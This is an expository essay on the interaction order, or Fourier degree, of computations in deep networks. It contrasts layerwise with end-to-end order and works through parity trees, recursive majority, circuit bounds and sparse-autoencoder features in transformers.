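# Interaction order in deep networks, layer by layer and end to end

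## What does it mean for a computation to have low interaction order?

The interaction order of a computation is the largest number of its inputs that act jointly, beyond the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a bakery earns a fixed extra amount on sunny days and another fixed extra amount on market days. Its earnings then have order one in those two inputs. If sunshine adds more on market days than on other days, the sum must include a term for the pair, and the order is two. A term that depends jointly on three inputs makes the order three, and so on up to the number of inputs.

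The idea is old in statistics and theoretical computer science, where it is usually called interaction or degree. It matters for neural networks because researchers would like to explain a trained network's computation in small pieces. Knowing what each input does alone is enough to fully describe a computation of order one, but can be useless for a computation of high order. A deep network computes in many layers, and one layer can have a very different order from the whole network, so saying that a network "uses low-order interactions" has at least two meanings.

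### Joint effects as differences

Take a function $f$ of two inputs that are each on or off. Their interaction is

$$f(\text{both}) - f(\text{first only}) - f(\text{second only}) + f(\text{neither}).$$

The interaction between two inputs is the effect of turning the first on while the second is on, minus the same effect while the second is off. If $f$ is additive, so that $f = c + a(x_1) + b(x_2)$, the interaction is zero. When the difference is expanded, $c$ appears twice with each sign, and each value of $a$ and $b$ appears once with each sign, so all the terms cancel.

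For AND, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the result is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. For XOR, which is true when exactly one of the two inputs is true, it is $0 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -2$. *Beyond expressiveness in pairwise and higher-order models* (Rommens, Traversa and colleagues, 2026) shows that no additive function can compute XOR. An additive function's values at (0,0) and (1,1) must have the same sum as its values at (1,0) and (0,1), but for XOR these sums are 0 and 2.

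The recipe extends to larger sets. For three inputs, one adds the function's values at all eight on-off combinations, with a plus sign when an even number of the three are off and a minus sign when an odd number are. A term that ignores one of the three inputs has the same value whether that input is on or off, so its contributions cancel in pairs. So if the three-way difference is not zero, the function cannot be written as a sum of pieces that each depend on at most two inputs. Rommens and colleagues also prove the converse for on-off inputs. If the differences are zero for all sets larger than $d$, the function is a sum of pieces that each depend on at most $d$ inputs. The order therefore depends only on the input-output map, and rewriting the rule in the same variables cannot lower it.

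### Functions as sums of products

The standard bookkeeping for all these joint effects writes true as $-1$ and false as $+1$. Every real-valued function of $n$ such inputs then has exactly one expression of the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{S} \hat f(S) \prod_{i \in S} x_i ,$$

where $S$ runs over all subsets of the inputs, the empty one included. This is the Fourier expansion, or Walsh expansion, and O'Donnell (2014), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, develops the whole theory from it. No input appears squared, because $x_i^2$ is always 1. The coefficient $\hat f(S)$ is the average, over all $2^n$ inputs, of $f(x)$ times the product for $S$. The degree of $f$ is the size of the largest set with a nonzero coefficient, and it equals the interaction order.

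A function that simply returns its first input has the expansion $x_1$. XOR of two bits is $x_1x_2$, since the product is $-1$ exactly when one of the two is $-1$. AND of two bits is

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12 x_1x_2 ,$$

which equals $-1$ when both inputs are $-1$ and $+1$ otherwise.

When every input is an independent fair coin flip, different products of inputs are uncorrelated, so the squared coefficients add up to the average of $f^2$. Without the constant term, they add up to the variance of $f$. The Fourier weight at level $k$ is the part of the variance that comes from products of $k$ inputs. O'Donnell leaves it as a sum of squares, but dividing it by the variance lets us compare functions with different spreads. For AND, each of the four squared coefficients is a quarter. Excluding the constant term, the two single-input terms account for two thirds of the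 variance, and the pair accounts for the remaining third.

| Function | Share at level 1 | Share at level 2 | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single input | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| XOR of two bits | 0% | 100% | 2 |
| AND of two bits | 67% | 33% | 2 |

The coefficients are averaged forms of the same finite differences. With more than two inputs, the interaction of a pair can depend on the values of the other inputs, and the pair's coefficient is a quarter of its interaction averaged over all settings of those inputs. Interactions can cancel in this average. In the XOR of three bits, the first two inputs interact with strength $-2$ when the third is off and $+2$ when it is on. The average is zero, so the pair has no term of its own, and the function's dependence on its inputs is entirely in the three-way term.

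### Order at a tolerance

A function's exact degree can depend on a negligible term. A coefficient of one in a billion on a product of fifty inputs gives a function degree fifty, though nobody could detect the term in practice. Low-degree concentration accounts for the size of the coefficients. A function $f$ is $\varepsilon$-concentrated on degree up to $k$ if its squared coefficients above level $k$ sum to at most $\varepsilon$. *Spectral Concentration and Learning* (Bun, 2022) gives a short proof that this sum is the smallest mean squared error with which a polynomial of degree at most $k$ can approximate $f$. Deleting the terms of $f$ above degree $k$ gives the polynomial that achieves this error.

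If $\varepsilon$ is a fraction of the variance, this becomes the order at a tolerance, which is the smallest $k$ such that terms above order $k$ carry at most that fraction. AND of two bits has order one at a tolerance of 40 percent and order two at 10 percent. XOR has order two at every tolerance below 100 percent. Majority voting with an odd number of voters has an exact degree equal to the number of voters, but when that number is large, its order-one terms carry about 64 percent of the variance ($2/\pi$), according to *Some Topics in Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2008). For any fixed tolerance, the order of majority stays under a bound that does not depend on the number of voters.

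Statisticians call the order at a tolerance of 1 percent the effective dimension "in the superposition sense". *High-Dimensional Quasi-Monte Carlo via Combinatorial Discrepancy* (2025) restates this definition. A related summary is the mean dimension, the average number of inputs in a term, weighted by the term's variance. It is 4/3 for AND of two bits and 2 for XOR. Owen and Hoyt applied it to a neural network classifier in *Efficient Estimation of the ANOVA Mean Dimension* (2021).

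Whether a function has low interaction order can depend on whether error is measured in absolute terms or as a share of the variance. AND of ten bits is true on one input in 1,024. Bun uses the general case as an example of a function that has full degree but is almost constant. For ten bits, always answering "false" gives a mean squared error of about 0.004, so the order is zero by absolute error. But all the products in the function's expansion have coefficients of the same size, so each level's share of the variance is proportional to the number of sets of that size, and most of the variance lies at levels four to six. At a tolerance of 5 percent of the variance, the order is eight. The share of the variance is the better measure for someone who wants to know how the network detects the rare combination, but someone who wants to predict the typical output can ignore it.

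### Inputs, degree and number of terms

People sometimes call a function "simple" because it depends on few inputs, has low degree, or has few terms in its expansion. These are different properties. The first implies the other two, since a function of $m$ inputs has degree at most $m$ and at most $2^m$ terms. But a low-degree function can depend on many inputs and have many terms, and a single-term function can have high degree and depend on many inputs.

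| Function (inputs ±1) | Inputs it depends on | Degree | Nonzero terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1 + \dots + x_{10}$ | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| "If $x_1$ then $x_2$, else $x_3$" | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| XOR of ten bits | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| AND of ten bits | 10 | 10 | 1,024 |

The number of terms is the least reliable of the three because it depends on how the inputs are coded. If they are coded as 0 and 1 instead of $+1$ and $-1$, the AND of ten bits is the single product $x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}$, while the XOR of ten bits has 1,023 terms. (The XOR of two bits is $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$.) Both functions have degree ten under either coding.

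Low degree limits the number of inputs when the output is a single bit. O'Donnell proves that a $\pm1$-valued function of degree $k$ depends on at most $k \cdot 2^{k-1}$ inputs, so a function of degree two depends on at most four. Real-valued functions have no such limit, as the plain sum in the table shows. The quantities inside a neural network are mostly real-valued, so low order there does not imply few inputs.

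A rule with a short description can still have high interaction order. "Return the parity of the inputs" is a complete rule for any number of bits, and it has the highest possible order. Rommens and colleagues contrast this with a weighted sum with randomly drawn weights, which takes a long list of numbers to write down but has order one.

### Which variables, and which inputs?

Interaction order depends on the choice of variables and input distribution. For example, XOR has order two in the bits $x_1$ and $x_2$, but order one if "exactly one of the two is true" is already a variable, because computing XOR then only requires copying that variable.

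The distribution matters even when the variables stay fixed. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, prove a formula for inputs that are on independently with probability $p$. The share of variance above order $r$ is

$$\frac{\sum_{|B| > r} \,[p(1-p)]^{|B|}\,\big(\text{average difference over } B\big)^2}{\text{variance of } f} .$$

For AND of two bits the share that belongs to the pair works out at $(1-p)/(1+p)$. For XOR it is $2p(1-p)/(1-2p(1-p))$. The two move in opposite directions as the inputs become rare:

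| Each input is on | Pair's share in AND | Pair's share in XOR |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 33% | 100% |
| 10% of the time | 82% | 22% |
| 1% of the time | 98% | 2% |

XOR, the standard example of a pure interaction, becomes almost additive when both inputs are almost always off. It equals the sum of its inputs except when both are on, which is then rare. AND is 1 only in that rare case. This matters for language models because the features that researchers find in them are off most of the time.

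Correlation between inputs can also change a function's interaction order. If two bits always agree, XOR is constant and AND equals either bit alone, so their orders on the inputs that actually occur are zero and one, respectively. If the bits are only partly correlated, the product terms are no longer orthogonal, and the variance can't be divided into a separate share for each. *A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures* (2014) constructs a decomposition for that case, but most measurements on neural networks avoid the problem by switching inputs on and off independently. This gives the network combinations of inputs that it would rarely or never receive in use.

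### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

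The two kinds of layer are attention layers, which move information between positions, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process it within a position (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). An MLP layer multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The matrices alone could only produce terms of order one, so the joint terms come from the nonlinear function. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. If $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ is their AND. A single unit can also compute the AND of $n$ such inputs, as $\text{ReLU}(a_1 + \dots + a_n - n + 1)$. So a layer does not automatically have low order, and we have to measure whether the layers of a trained network do. Attention also produces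 joint terms, because it multiplies the content it moves by a weight that depends on the content of both positions.

The individual numbers in the residual stream are seldom good variables, so researchers work with features instead. A feature is a direction in the vector space, or a learned unit, that they treat as a single variable of the computation. A network can represent more features than its vector has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, which is called superposition. For instance, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) simulates a residual stream with up to 100 features in 50 dimensions.

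The interaction order one measures depends on which features are chosen as variables. Ma, Mei and Sala tested this with features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to rewrite an internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one position, ran the rest of the model on 384 random subsets of them with the others removed, and measured how well a sum of separate feature effects predicted the model's behaviour. For Mistral-7B on subject-verb agreement, this additive fit left a median of 2.2 percent of the variance unexplained. They then rotated the 16 directions within the space they span, keeping their total unchanged, and the median rose to 12 percent. At a tolerance of 5 percent, the same computation on a typical prompt therefore has order one in the learned features and a higher order in the rotated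 ones. The additive fit left less variance unexplained with the learned features than with the rotated ones in all 18 combinations of model and task.

The input distribution in this experiment is artificial, since a model reading ordinary text does not lose half of its strongest features at random. When Ma and colleagues subtracted only half of each selected contribution instead of removing it entirely, the unexplained share fell in eight of the nine settings they tried. The effects of smaller disturbances look more additive, as one would expect of any reasonably smooth function.

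### One layer or the whole network

We still have to choose where the computation starts and stops. The layerwise order is the order of a single layer's outputs as functions of the features that enter it. The end-to-end order is the order of the network's output as a function of its original inputs, or of the features at some named earlier layer, without considering the steps in between separately.

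Both views are in use. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) measures interactions end to end, by masking subsets of a language model's input variables and computing interactions from the resulting outputs. The Mistral experiment is also end-to-end, from layer 24 onwards, because removing the features affects the output through all the remaining layers. *Circuit Tracing* works step by step. It replaces the MLP layers with a more interpretable substitute and traces the computation on one prompt. Some authors also use "order" to mean something else, which can cause confusion. In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), it is the number of other inputs present when measuring the interaction of a pair, so an interaction of order 20 is still between two inputs, with 20 others present.

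Layerwise and end-to-end order can differ greatly in the same network, because orders can multiply when one layer feeds the next. Even if each layer contains only pairwise interactions, the output can have joint terms in dozens of the prompt's words. The number of interactions a full explanation would have to list also depends on whether it describes each layer or the whole network. Anyone claiming low order therefore has to specify which map they mean, along with the variables, the input distribution and the tolerance.

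## How does depth turn low-order steps into a high-order function?

Each layer of a network computes with the results of the layer before it. If a first-layer feature depends on a pair of inputs, and a second-layer feature depends on a pair of first-layer features, the second-layer feature can depend jointly on four inputs. A third layer can reach eight, so the maximum possible order grows exponentially with the number of layers. This maximum doesn't determine how much of the output's variance lies in the high-order terms, which depends on how the layers connect.

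### Degrees multiply

Suppose the inputs are $\pm1$ and every feature is a sum of products of at most $k$ features from the previous layer. Then after $L$ layers, each feature has interaction order at most $k^L$ in the original inputs.

The proof is by substitution. The features at any layer are polynomials in the original inputs. Let $D$ be their highest degree. A feature in the next layer is a sum of products of at most $k$ of these polynomials. Degrees add when polynomials multiply, so each product has degree at most $kD$, and so does their sum. Replacing $x_i^2$ with 1 when an input repeats can only lower the degree. At the inputs $D = 1$, so the degree is at most $k$ after one layer, $k^2$ after two and $k^L$ after $L$.

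The bound also implies a minimum depth for a function of a given order. Nine layers of pairwise steps reach order 512 at most, so a function of order 1,000 needs at least ten.

The $k^L$ bound can fail when the intermediate features are real numbers. The AND unit $\text{ReLU}(a_1 + \dots + a_n - n + 1)$ computes a sum and then applies a ReLU. The sum has order one in the inputs, and the ReLU has order one in the sum because it depends on a single number. Multiplying these orders gives one, but the unit has order $n$. The substitution fails because the ReLU is not a sum of products of its input. Even a square, which involves only one variable, produces pairwise products when that variable is a sum. The bound therefore requires either that every intermediate feature takes only two values, or that the layers are polynomials and $k$ counts powers, so that $h^2$ has degree two. A ReLU network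 with graded features meets neither condition exactly.

### When the bound is exact

If the features multiplied together never share an input, the degrees multiply exactly. Suppose $g$ is applied to each of several separate blocks of inputs, and $f$ combines the results. Choose a largest set $S$ of blocks with a nonzero term in $f$, and a largest product of inputs with a nonzero term in $g$. Multiplying one copy of that product from each block in $S$ gives a product of $\deg f \cdot \deg g$ inputs. No other term of $f$ can cancel it, because such a term would have to involve every block in $S$ and at least one more, and $S$ is already as large as possible. The coefficient is therefore a product of nonzero numbers, so it is nonzero.

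*Separations between Combinatorial Measures for Transitive Functions* (2021) lists the multiplication of degrees as folklore. In *A General Composition Theorem for Approximate Degree* (2026), Pednekar and Podder instead credit it to earlier work, including a paper by Avishay Tal on the composition of Boolean functions.

The order can multiply from layer to layer and still stay well below the number of inputs. Pednekar and Podder use a function of degree two in four bits $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ (each 0 or 1), which equals

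$$a(1-b-d) + b(1-c) + cd .$$

Its value is always 0 or 1. Nesting it in $L$ layers gives a function of $4^L$ inputs with order $2^L$, so three layers give order 8 on 64 inputs.

Degrees still multiply when a small worst-case error is allowed. The approximate degree of a Boolean function is the lowest degree of a polynomial that comes within 1/3 of the right answer on every input. Pednekar and Podder prove that approximate degrees multiply on separate blocks, up to a constant factor, for every pair of Boolean functions that are defined on all inputs. They supply the lower bound, and Alexander Sherstov had already proved the upper bound. The constant factor can build up with depth, so the theorem is most informative for a few layers. Average error behaves differently, as recursive majority will show.

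### Parity from two-input steps

When bits are $\pm1$, the XOR of two bits is their product. Three layers of two-input XORs compute the parity of eight bits:

$$y_1 = x_1x_2,\quad y_2 = x_3x_4,\quad y_3 = x_5x_6,\quad y_4 = x_7x_8$$

$$z_1 = y_1y_2,\quad z_2 = y_3y_4$$

$$\text{output} = z_1z_2 = x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6x_7x_8 .$$

Every step has order two, and the output has order $2^3 = 8$. The order also depends on where one starts:

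| Variables | Order of the output |
|---|---|
| Second-layer features $z$ | 2 |
| First-layer features $y$ | 4 |
| Original bits $x$ | 8 |

Seven four-row truth tables, one for each XOR, fully describe this network. A single table that maps the inputs directly to the output needs 256 rows. All of the function's variance lies in its one term of order eight, so its order is eight at every tolerance below 100 percent. Someone who knows only seven of the eight input bits can predict the output no better than chance.

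The MLP layers of a transformer could carry out these steps. For bits coded as 0 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(a+b) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ is the XOR of $a$ and $b$, so each XOR needs two units and the whole tree needs fourteen. This construction does not show whether training finds such weights.

### Recursive majority

In the parity tree, no step has any additive part, so it is hardly surprising that the whole has none either. Recursive majority is a harder case for intuition because each of its steps is mostly additive. Voters form groups of three, each group elects the candidate with two or three votes, the winners form groups of three in turn, and so on for $L$ layers. Blais, Tan and Wan (2015), in *An inequality for the Fourier spectrum of parity decision trees*, define it on $3^L$ inputs and start from the expansion of a single step:

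$$\text{Maj}_3(x_1,x_2,x_3) = \tfrac12(x_1+x_2+x_3) - \tfrac12 x_1x_2x_3 .$$

Each of the four squared coefficients is 1/4. Three of the terms each involve a single vote, so an additive function explains 75 percent of the variance, and the three-way term accounts for the other 25 percent.

With a second layer, nine voters produce three group winners $m_1, m_2, m_3$, and the output is $\tfrac12(m_1+m_2+m_3) - \tfrac12 m_1m_2m_3$. The sum of the winners carries 3/4 of the variance. Of this, each winner's share splits between levels 1 and 3 as it does in a single step, so the sum contributes $3/4 \times 3/4 = 9/16$ at level 1 and $3/4 \times 1/4 = 3/16$ at level 3.

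The product of the winners carries the remaining 1/4. When it is multiplied out, each group contributes either one vote, with weight 3/4, or all three votes, with weight 1/4. If all three groups contribute one vote, the term has order three and weight $(3/4)^3 = 27/64$. If one group contributes three votes, the order is five, and the three ways of choosing that group give $3 \times (3/4)^2 \times 1/4 = 27/64$. In the same way, orders seven and nine have weights 9/64 and 1/64. Multiplying these by 1/4 and adding the two parts gives:

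| Level | From the sum | From the product | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144/256 | 0 | 56.3% |
| 3 | 48/256 | 27/256 | 29.3% |
| 5 | 0 | 27/256 | 10.5% |
| 7 | 0 | 9/256 | 3.5% |
| 9 | 0 | 1/256 | 0.4% |

This calculation works because the groups share no voters and each group's vote is balanced, meaning both results are equally likely. *A Lower Bound on the Constant in the Fourier Min-Entropy/Influence Conjecture* (2022) proves that under these conditions every coefficient of the combined function is the outer coefficient times the inner ones. For recursive majority, *Parity Decision Tree Complexity is Greater Than Granularity* (2018) explains that no terms cancel because the expansion of a step has no constant term, so different outer terms never produce the same set of voters.

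For any number of layers, Blais and colleagues show that the coefficients of the single votes add up to $(3/2)^L$. All $3^L$ voters have the same role, so each coefficient is $(3/2)^L / 3^L = 1/2^L$. Squaring this and multiplying by the number of voters gives the level-1 weight:

$$3^L \cdot \frac{1}{4^L} = \left(\frac34\right)^L .$$

After ten layers, the additive share of the variance is 5.6 percent. So a network can be mostly additive in every layer but hardly additive from end to end. Replacing every step with its best additive approximation, $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2+x_3)$, preserves the same fraction of the output's variance. Each replacement keeps 75 percent of the variance of its own step, so the whole chain keeps only $(3/4)^L$ of the variance of the output.

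The order rises much more slowly if one allows a tolerance or takes an average. *Scaling limits for the threshold window* (2014) shows that the total influence of iterated majority is a fixed factor raised to the number of layers. For a balanced function with outputs $\pm1$, total influence is the average order of the terms, weighted by their share of the variance (the mean dimension). The factor is 3/2 for groups of three and 15/8 for groups of five. Continuing the calculation to a third layer gives:

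| Layers | Exact order | Level-1 weight | Average order | Order at 5% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 75% | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 56% | 2.25 | 5 |
| 3 | 27 | 42% | 3.4 | 9 |

In the three-layer function, the term that involves all 27 voters accounts for less than 0.000002% of the variance. With ten layers, the function has an exact order of 59,049 but an average order of about 58.

A polynomial with small worst-case error, meaning one that is roughly right on every possible vote, needs a degree that grows at least as fast as $2^L$, compared with $1.5^L$ for the average order. *Approximate Degree Composition for Recursive Functions* (Chakraborty, Kayal and colleagues, 2024) uses spectral sensitivity, which is computed from the pairs of inputs that differ in one bit and have different outputs. Spectral sensitivity is 2 for a single majority of three and multiplies from layer to layer.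 The degree the polynomial needs, called the approximate degree, is at least a constant times the spectral sensitivity.

If the steps were much more additive than 75 percent, the loss per layer would hardly matter. But when features are single bits, a step that is 99 percent additive is close to copying or negating one input bit. This follows from a theorem of Friedgut, Kalai and Naor, which O'Donnell presents: a $\pm1$-valued function with almost all of its weight at level 1 nearly always agrees with one of its inputs or with that input's negation. Real-valued features face no such limit, since a sum of many inputs is perfectly additive.

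The problem remains with larger groups. A single large majority has only about 64 percent of its weight at level 1, and nesting makes the result much more sensitive to small changes in the votes. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) gives the formula for large two-tier elections. If each vote flips with a probability of one in 10,000, the result changes about 0.6 percent of the time with a single large majority and about 5 percent of the time with two tiers. Applying the formula once more gives about 14 percent for three tiers.

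Such sensitivity indicates high order. Flipping each input with probability $\delta$ shrinks the average contribution of a term of order $k$ by the factor $(1-2\delta)^k$, which is very close to 1 unless $k$ is large. A balanced function with no terms above order 500 would change its result at most 4.8 percent of the time under the same flips, so the two-tier election must have terms above order 500. The second tier also raises the upper bound on the order at a fixed tolerance $\varepsilon$. O'Donnell uses noise sensitivity to prove a general bound of about $1/\varepsilon^2$ for one tier and $1/\varepsilon^4$ for two, up to constants.

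### Why networks often stay below the bound

The order cannot exceed the number of inputs. A running XOR also computes the parity of eight bits by combining the first two, then adding one more bit at each step. This takes seven layers of order two, so $k^L$ is 128, but the order still cannot exceed eight.

Terms can also cancel when features share inputs. If $y_1 = x_1x_2$ and $y_2 = x_2x_3$, their product is $x_1x_3$, because $x_2^2 = 1$. The product has order two, although the bound allows four. Sums can remove interactions too. Adding $x_1x_2 + x_3$ to $x_4 - x_1x_2$ leaves $x_3 + x_4$, which is additive although both parts have order two.

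Shared inputs can have a large effect. *Noise Sensitivity and Stability of Deep Neural Networks for Binary Classification* (2023) studies a network in which every unit takes the majority of three neighbouring units below it, and adjacent units share two of their three inputs. The steps are the same as in recursive majority, but $L$ layers now cover only $2L+1$ inputs. The paper proves that the output can be found by searching outwards from the middle input on both sides until two neighbouring inputs agree; the output is their common value. At each step, with probability 1/4, neither side has an agreeing pair, so the search goes beyond distance $r$ with probability $1/4^r$.

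This keeps the order low. Consider an approximation that reads only the seven middle inputs, returns the correct output if the search ends there, and returns 0 otherwise. Its mean squared error is at most 1/64, or 1.6 percent of the variance, so at a tolerance of 5 percent the order is at most seven at any depth. With separate groups, the order had already reached nine after three layers. Two networks with identical steps can therefore differ greatly in end-to-end order because of their wiring alone.

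Residual connections also hold the order down when each layer makes only a small change. Information in the residual stream can pass a layer without going through its nonlinear function, whereas in recursive majority every vote has to pass through every step. For a minimal model of a residual layer, let the stream hold a single number $h$, and let each layer add a small multiple of its square:

$$h \;\to\; h + e\,h^2 .$$

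Two layers give

$$h + 2e\,h^2 + 2e^2h^3 + e^3h^4 .$$

Each layer adds $e$ to the coefficient of $h^2$, so after $L$ layers the coefficient is $Le$. A cubic term arises when one layer creates a quadratic term and a later layer multiplies it by $h$. There are $L(L-1)/2$ such pairs of layers, and each contributes $2e^2$, because the cross term in a square appears twice. The cubic coefficient is therefore $L(L-1)e^2$.

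With $e = 0.01$ and ten layers, the quadratic coefficient is 0.1 and the cubic one is 0.009. The highest power is $h^{1024}$, the maximum the bound allows, but its coefficient is $e^{1023}$, or $10^{-2046}$. If $h$ is a sum of the original inputs, $h^m$ contains products of up to $m$ different inputs, so small coefficients on high powers make the high-order interactions weak too.

How quickly the terms shrink depends mostly on the product $Le$, the total strength of all the layers:

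| Layers | $e$ | Coefficient of $h^2$ | Coefficient of $h^3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |

A hundred weak layers can produce interactions as strong as those from ten layers that are each ten times stronger. The size of $h$ also matters. With ten layers and $e = 0.01$, setting $h = 10$ makes the linear and quadratic terms both 10 and the cubic term 9. Residual connections therefore keep the order low only while the layers' combined change to the stream is small compared with the stream.

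### Bounds from depth and size

For some kinds of circuit, theorems limit the approximate order by depth and size, whatever the wiring. The best known is due to Linial, Mansour and Nisan. It covers circuits of AND and OR gates in $d$ layers, with $d$ at least two. A gate can take any number of inputs, and NOT applies only to the original inputs. The size $s$ is the number of gates below the output gate. In the form that O'Donnell proves, for uniformly random inputs and $\varepsilon$ up to 1/2, the squared coefficients of the circuit's $\pm1$-valued function add up to at most $\varepsilon$ above level

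$$O\big(\log(s/\varepsilon)\big)^{d-1}\cdot \log(1/\varepsilon).$$

If the depth is fixed and the size is a polynomial in the number of inputs $n$, this level is a power of $\log n$, which is far below $n$ when $n$ is large. The $O$ notation leaves out a constant, so the formula describes how the level grows but doesn't give its value for a particular circuit.

In these circuits the layerwise order can be very high, since an AND gate with $n$ inputs has order $n$. The approximate order is low because such a gate is almost always "false" on random inputs. The proof uses this by fixing most of the inputs to random values, which usually makes gates with many inputs constant. Håstad's switching lemma shows that the two lowest layers of what remains very probably shrink to a short series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. One can then rewrite ORs of ANDs as ANDs of ORs, or the reverse, and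 merge them with the layer above. Each round removes a layer and leaves free only about one in $\log(s/\varepsilon)$ of the inputs that were still free, which produces the powers of the logarithm. After the last round, the remaining function very probably has low degree. The original function therefore has little weight on very high-order terms, because otherwise many inputs of those terms would have stayed free and the remaining function would still have high degree.

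Parity has all of its weight at level $n$, so small circuits of fixed depth cannot compute it. A circuit of depth $d$ that computes parity correctly on noticeably more than half of all inputs has size at least $2^{\Omega(n^{1/(d-1)})}$, where $\Omega$ hides a constant factor in the exponent. The tree of XORs can stay small because its depth grows with the number of inputs. Each XOR takes two layers of AND and OR gates, so a tree for $n$ bits has about $2\log_2 n$ layers.

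The theorem does not apply to neural networks, because their units add up weighted inputs. A single unit that compares a sum with a threshold can compute the majority of $n$ bits. An AND/OR circuit of fixed depth needs size $2^{n^{\Omega(1)}}$ to compute the same function, as O'Donnell derives from a related bound on total influence.

Ganor, Komargodski and Raz (2012), in *The Spectrum of Small DeMorgan Formulas*, prove a bound that depends on a formula's size rather than its depth. A De Morgan formula is a tree of AND, OR and NOT gates with at most two inputs each, in which every intermediate result feeds only one later gate. Its size $s$ is the number of leaves, counting an input each time it appears. If the formula computes a balanced function and the inputs are uniformly random, the function's weight lies mostly on terms of order up to about $\sqrt{s}$. The proof first shows that flipping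 each input with probability $p$ changes the output with probability at most $p\sqrt{s}$. For example, when $p$ is 0.001, the output of a formula with 10,000 leaves changes at most 10 percent of the time.

Their explicit bound implies that, for a formula with $s$ leaves, terms of order below $2\sqrt{s}/\tau$ carry all but a share $\tau$ of the variance. For 10,000 leaves and a tolerance of 10 percent, the threshold is order 2,000. For 400 leaves at the same tolerance, it is order 400, which is uninformative because a formula with 400 leaves has at most 400 inputs.

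The square-root bound cannot be improved, because parity reaches it. The XOR of $a$ and $b$, written as a formula, is "$a$ and not $b$, or $b$ and not $a$", which uses each input twice. Each layer of the XOR tree therefore multiplies the number of leaves by four while it doubles the order. Parity of eight bits takes three layers, so its formula has $4^3 = 64$ leaves and its order is $8 = \sqrt{64}$.

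The square-root limit depends on the rule against reusing results. If later gates can share an intermediate result, three AND and OR gates are enough for each XOR, and parity of $n$ bits takes only $3(n-1)$ gates. The order is then about a third of the number of gates, far above the square root. Features in a neural network usually feed many later units, so the number of units does not limit the network's order in this way.

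## What does each kind of low-order claim rule out?

A network in which every layer has low interaction order can still compute any function of its input bits. A gate with two inputs has order at most two, and circuits of such gates can compute every function from bits to a bit. Low order in every layer therefore rules out functions only when the number of gates or layers is also limited. Low end-to-end order rules out far more, provided that the order is exact and the output is a single bit.

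### Any function from two-input gates

Take a yes-or-no function $f$ of $n$ bits. Fixing the first bit to 1 leaves a function $f_1$ of the other bits, and fixing it to 0 leaves another, $f_0$. Then

$$f = (x_1 \text{ and } f_1)\ \text{ or }\ (\text{not } x_1 \text{ and } f_0).$$

This joins two smaller functions with three two-input gates, if the gate for "not $x_1$ and $f_0$" includes the negation. We can split $f_1$ and $f_0$ in the same way and repeat until each function has two bits left and is a single gate. Each extra bit doubles the number of gates and adds three, so $n$ bits take at most $2^n - 3$ gates. It also adds two layers, for a depth of $2n-3$. Any function of ten bits therefore has a circuit of at most 1,021 gates in 17 layers, whatever its end-to-end order.

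A neural network can implement this circuit gate by gate. With bits coded as 0 and 1, every function of two bits has the form $c + \alpha a + \beta b + \gamma ab$, and $ab$ equals $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$. One ReLU unit per gate is enough, since later layers can read the linear terms from the residual stream.

If features can take graded values, requiring every step to have order one rules out no Boolean function $f$, because two such steps, a weighted sum and a ReLU, make an AND unit. A single layer can hold one AND unit for each input on which $f$ is true, and the output can add them up. For the input 1, 0, 1, the unit is $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + (1-x_2) + x_3 - 2)$.

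### The number of gates and layers

These constructions need up to about $2^n$ gates or units, and most functions have no circuit that is much smaller. Claude Shannon showed this in 1949 by counting. A truth table for $n$ bits has $2^n$ rows, each with a 0 or a 1, so there are $2^{2^n}$ functions. In a circuit with $s$ gates, each gate computes one of the 16 functions of two bits and takes each of its inputs from one of at most $n+s$ places. The number of circuits is therefore at most

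$$\big(16\,(n+s)^2\big)^s .$$

There are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ functions of 20 bits but fewer than $2^{1{,}012{,}500}$ circuits with up to 30,000 gates, so fewer than one function in $2^{36{,}000}$ has a circuit that small. By the same count, nearly all functions of 100 bits need more than $10^{27}$ gates.

Depth limits work similarly. Copying every reused result turns a circuit of $L$ layers into a tree with at most $2^L$ leaves. There are too few 16-layer trees to compute most functions of 20 bits, so most need at least 17 layers. The construction above uses 37.

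"Every step has order two and there are at most a million steps" is a strong restriction on functions of 100 bits. For a trained network, though, this restriction already follows from the network's size. A computer made of two-input gates can run the network, so anything the network computes at finite precision has a circuit of such gates. A layerwise claim about the network therefore has to be about the steps it actually takes. A unit that detects an AND of 50 features takes a step of order 50, even though a tree of 49 two-input gates would give the same answer.

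### Compositional sparsity

Tomaso Poggio of MIT and his colleagues have built a theory of deep learning around decomposition into small steps. In *Position*, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) call a function of $d$ variables compositionally sparse if it is a composition of at most polynomially many functions, each depending on at most a constant number of variables. They prove that every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time has this property.

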